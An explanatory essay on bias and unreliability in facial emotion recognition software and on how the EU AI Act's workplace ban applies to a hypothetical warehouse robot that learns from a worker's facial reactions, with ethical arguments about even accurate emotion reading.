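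Rhue also compared players with similar smiles, because White players might have smiled more in their photographs. Face++ still scored Black players as angrier, however broadly they smiled. Microsoft's program scored Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but this gap disappeared as the smiles widened. In one pair of photographs, Face++ detected both players' smiles but gave the Black player, Darren Collison, nearly as high a score for anger as for happiness. At least part of that error must have arisen after the program detected the smile.

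The ratios don't show how large the scores were, so a contempt score three times as high may still be tiny. Nobody asked the players how they felt. Even so, there is probably no good reason to read more anger into one of two equally broad smiles. Microsoft's error would matter a lot for a robot, because most of the expressions a robot sees are faint.

### Newer audits

*Faces of Fairness* (2025) compared seven image-recognition models on four measures of bias. Differences were largest by race and smallest by age. Two models designed for facial expressions, POSTER and CEPrompt, were highly accurate but mostly ranked between third and sixth for bias, so the most accurate detector isn't necessarily the fairest. ResNet, an older general-purpose design, was the least biased on three of the four measures.

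The largest bias scores came from a measure called treatment equality, which compares the ratio of missed cases to false alarms across groups. Suppose a detector makes 30 mistakes about anger in each of two groups of 100 people. In the first group it misses 20 angry people and wrongly labels 10 others angry, while in the second it misses 10 and wrongly labels 20. Its accuracy is 70% in both groups, but the second has twice as many false alarms. Some of the high scores may arise because the measure is unstable when mistakes are rare, since going from two false alarms to one doubles the ratio.

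*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) notes that earlier audits of this kind compared at most two races. It tested models trained on AffectNet and RAF-DB, two widely used collections of labelled faces, on FairFace, a large set of photographs labelled by observed race. FairFace doesn't record what the people were feeling, so although such a test can show that a model labels people in one group angry more often, some of that difference could come from the photographs.

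Robots increasingly rely on vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) measured how likely five small models of this type were to answer "Yes" when asked whether a pictured person had a given personality trait. The models tended to attribute negative traits to people with darker skin and positive traits to people with lighter skin. Four of the five gave women average or below-average probabilities for every negative trait. These results count the traits above or below average, so they don't show how large the differences are. They also concern personality rather than expressions, but a robot that uses such a model to judge whether a worker looks annoyed would be relying on the same associations between faces and character.

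### Three tools and one face

Software can also misread a face in ways unrelated to race. For *Towards Context-Aware Facial Emotion Reaction Database for Dyadic Interaction Settings*, Sham, Khan and colleagues (2023) filmed 60 people at Tallinn University as they watched videos of strangers making faces. They asked the viewers to imagine each stranger as, for example, a best friend or someone they hated, and to respond as they would in real life. They then analysed the recordings with three tools and illustrated the results with one person from the videos and one viewer.

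| Tool | Person acting neutral, happy, unhappy, angry, surprised | Viewer who smiled |
|---|---|---|
| iMotions | Roughly the right sequence | Roughly right |
| Py-Feat | Mostly anger | Happy, but with far too much fear |
| Mini-Xception (measures only pleasantness) | Right except for "unhappy", which it read as neutral | Neutral |

One actor and one viewer are too few to rank the tools, and the researchers judged the match by eye. The disagreement is still a problem for anyone who wants to use facial expressions as a reward signal. The same smile would count as praise with one tool and as nothing with another, so what the robot learned would depend on which software its designers chose.

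In May 2026, Sham defended a doctoral thesis based partly on this work. Tallinn University's *Doctoral Research* reports that models trained on only one demographic group showed a significant accuracy gap, which disappeared when the training data were diverse. The Brighter Side of News' *New webcam-based AI system reads and responds to human facial expressions* describes a supporting study, which found that diverse data reduce bias but do not necessarily remove it, and that improving a model's overall performance can increase bias if the training data remain unbalanced. Both results can hold, because a gap that closes in one test can remain in another.

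### What personalisation can repair

Whether a robot can correct a measurement error by learning about one person depends on the kind of error. A simple model is

measured movement = *c* + *d* × actual movement + random error

Here *c* is a constant error for this person's face, and *d* is the share of the movement that the software registers. Subtracting the person's baseline removes *c*, and a few labelled reactions can correct for *d* if the software registers enough of the movement.

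Rescaling can't restore information that the detector has lost. Suppose a worker's eyebrows drop 1 millimetre further after a bad event than after a good one, and the detector's random error has a standard deviation of 0.2 millimetres. The table shows how often a robot could classify an event correctly if good and bad events were equally common and it had learned the best cutoff for that worker.

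| Share of the movement registered (*d*) | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0 | 50% |

At *d* = 0.1, rescaling would magnify the random error along with the frown, as it does for people with Parkinson's disease. At *d* = 0, the readings after good and bad events have the same distribution, so even a thousand labels wouldn't help. The robot would need a better detector, a better camera or a different signal.

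Personalisation also requires the error to be stable. If *c* changes when the worker walks from a bright loading bay into a dim aisle, the robot has to learn a separate correction for each place. The people whose faces the software measures worst would give up the most privacy, because they would have to provide the most recordings and answers to get the same service.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

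Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from people's biometric data. Biometric data are personal data, such as facial images, produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, justifies the ban by citing serious concerns about the science, particularly because expressions of emotion "vary considerably across cultures and situations, and even within a single individual". It also lists the risk of discrimination, the intrusiveness of the technology, and the power that employers and schools have over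 workers and students.

In February 2025 the European Commission published *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which explains how it interprets the ban. The table shows some examples from the guidelines.

| What the system does | Status |
|---|---|
| Counts how often a newsreader smiles at the camera | Not emotion recognition |
| Detects that a driver is tired | Not emotion recognition, because fatigue is a physical state |
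| Infers an employee's anger towards customers from a frown or a missing smile | Prohibited |
| Tracks the anger of a call centre's staff by voice | Prohibited, with a narrow exception for personal training |
| Tracks the anger of a call centre's customers by voice | Not prohibited, but high-risk |
| Infers emotions from the wording of a text | Outside the ban, because it uses no biometric data |

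The exceptions are narrow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the guidelines limit therapeutic uses to certified medical devices and don't allow general monitoring of stress or burnout. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft or fraud. A robot for autism therapy might be lawful if it were certified. A storytelling robot that estimated children's feelings in a European kindergarten probably wouldn't be, since the ban covers education at every age.

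The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Annex III includes emotion recognition outside the ban, so a company selling a kitchen robot that reads its owner's emotions has until December 2027 to meet those duties. The amendment did not postpone the ban on reading workers' emotions.

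### A warehouse robot that never names an emotion

Suppose a warehouse robot brings crates to a worker who packs orders. A camera films her face, and a network trained directly on faces and rewards, as in EMPATHIC, turns each reaction into a number between −1 and +1. The robot uses these numbers to learn which crates to bring first. The system has no emotion labels such as "happy" or "angry". The guidelines explicitly count warehouses as workplaces, so the ban applies if the robot infers an emotion.

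There is a good case that estimating a reward from a worker's reactions counts as inferring an emotion. *Recital 18* lists satisfaction as an emotion, and a number that estimates how much the worker likes what the robot did is an estimate of her satisfaction. The Commission's guidelines say that the concept of emotion should be read broadly and that companies can't avoid the ban by calling anger an "attitude". Calling satisfaction a "reward" looks like the same kind of relabelling. The guidelines also mention monitoring learners' engagement as a use of emotion recognition, although engagement isn't on the recital's list.

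The robot's maker could reply that if the engineers trained the network on a log of wrong deliveries, the number only estimates whether the robot has made a mistake. The network wouldn't have to distinguish a worker who laughs at a wrong crate from one who frowns or looks puzzled. The maker could add that the definition depends on a system's purpose, which the Act derives from the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documents. Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* also notes that lawmakers dropped a reference to "states" from the definition. Perhaps they didn't mean to cover everything software might infer about a person's mind.

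The exemption for smiles and frowns helps the maker less. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) says that noting that a job candidate is smiling doesn't trigger the ban, but concluding that the candidate is happy does. A robot that only counted smiles wouldn't trigger the ban, but it would learn nothing from them. Once it treats a smile as evidence of something else, the maker again has to ask whether that something is an emotion.

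The training labels should probably decide the case. If they were workers' ratings of how satisfied they felt, the network infers satisfaction and the ban very likely applies. If they came from the delivery log, the maker has a serious argument that it doesn't. Personalisation weakens that argument, because the maker can hardly claim that the robot models only crates if it learns how strongly a particular worker shows pleasure in order to work out how pleased she is. The warehouse's use of the numbers also matters, because the ban covers use as well as sale. A manager who turned a month of readings into a morale score for each worker couldn't rely on what the manual said.

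A designer might instead train the network to predict whether the worker wants the robot to stop or carry on. These are intentions, which the Act mentions in its definition of emotion recognition but not in the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers intentions, while the Dutch data protection authority thinks it does. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so the courts would ultimately decide.

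The maker could also argue that a few measurements of eyebrows and lips aren't biometric data because they don't identify anyone. The definition in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires identification, but the AI Act's doesn't, and the Commission applies the AI Act's definition to the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under the Act's Recital 14, this definition should be read in the light of the GDPR. The maker would struggle to make the argument under either definition if its robot recognised each worker by face to load her personal settings.

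The safety exception might cover a robot that stops when someone looks frightened, if distance sensors and a stop button weren't enough. It wouldn't cover reading faces to learn the order of crates, and the warehouse couldn't reuse the safety recordings for that purpose. The simplest lawful design wouldn't read the worker's face. It could infer what she wants from the delivery log, which already records when she keeps sending the same crate back.

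### If the detectors become accurate

A ban that rests on poor science becomes harder to defend as the science improves. An employer with an accurate detector could argue that the recital's complaints about reliability no longer apply, but its concern about power would remain. The human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 (2024) identifies three reasons people give for banning uses of face recognition. One is inaccuracy. The other two, risks to rights that safeguards can't remove and the growing power of institutions over individuals, would still apply to an accurate system.

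Even that answer requires more than a high average accuracy. Suppose a detector is right 97% of the time for nine tenths of a company's workers and 77% of the time for the rest. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but the smaller group gets nearly eight times as many errors per person. An employer who claimed that the detector's accuracy removed the grounds for the ban would need to show that it was accurate for each group, in the warehouse and on new days.

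Alexandra Prégent, a philosopher at Leiden University, argues that these systems wouldn't be justified even if they read everyone correctly. In *Stellingen*, the propositions that accompany her 2026 thesis, she writes that the main ethical risk comes from the accuracy they may reach in future instead of their current errors. Her reason, given in *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies* (Prégent, 2026), is that people use expressions to do things as well as to show what they feel. Someone who is still irritated can sincerely apologise with a lowered gaze and a soft voice, because the apology commits him to behaving differently. If a device shows the other person his irritation, the apology may fail even though the device is right.

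In an example reported by RBC-Ukraine, a system detects that a surgeon is emotionally unstable before a difficult operation, and the hospital takes him off the case. He is going through a divorce and worrying about his child, but he has deliberately kept this out of his work. He now has to explain his private life to his employer. The example leaves out the possibility that the reading also predicts surgical errors, which would give the hospital a real reason to act on it. Even then, the hospital would need to judge him by his fitness to operate rather than his sadness.

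Asking workers for consent doesn't solve this, because someone who fears for her job can't easily refuse. Prégent therefore wants limits on what institutions may do with the readings, including a rule against using the readings in performance reviews and disciplinary decisions. Existing law already offers some protection. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls, stressing the weak position of employees. A warehouse not covered by the AI Act's ban could face a similar order.

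Prégent accepts that reading emotions could sometimes prevent harm, for example by exposing someone who hides malice behind politeness, but thinks that its spread into ordinary life would do too much harm. One objection is that manners would adapt, as they have to other technologies. She replies that some practices couldn't survive. People often offer forgiveness before their resentment has gone, and this would be impossible if forgiveness counted only once a machine had confirmed that the resentment was gone. Her reply seems too strong, since people could learn to ignore the machine, as they already ignore a friend's clenched jaw when she says all is forgiven, though this would be much harder if an employer trusted the machine.

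Prégent's argument applies less directly to the warehouse robot, which might use a reading to choose the next crate and then delete the reading without showing it to anyone. But if the worker says a crate is "fine" and the robot acts on her frown instead, it takes away her choice to let a small annoyance pass. Engineers tend to treat such polite answers as errors to correct, whereas Prégent's argument is a reason to accept them. Giving the worker's words priority and deleting the readings would meet much of the privacy objection, but it wouldn't make the robot lawful if the readings estimated her satisfaction.
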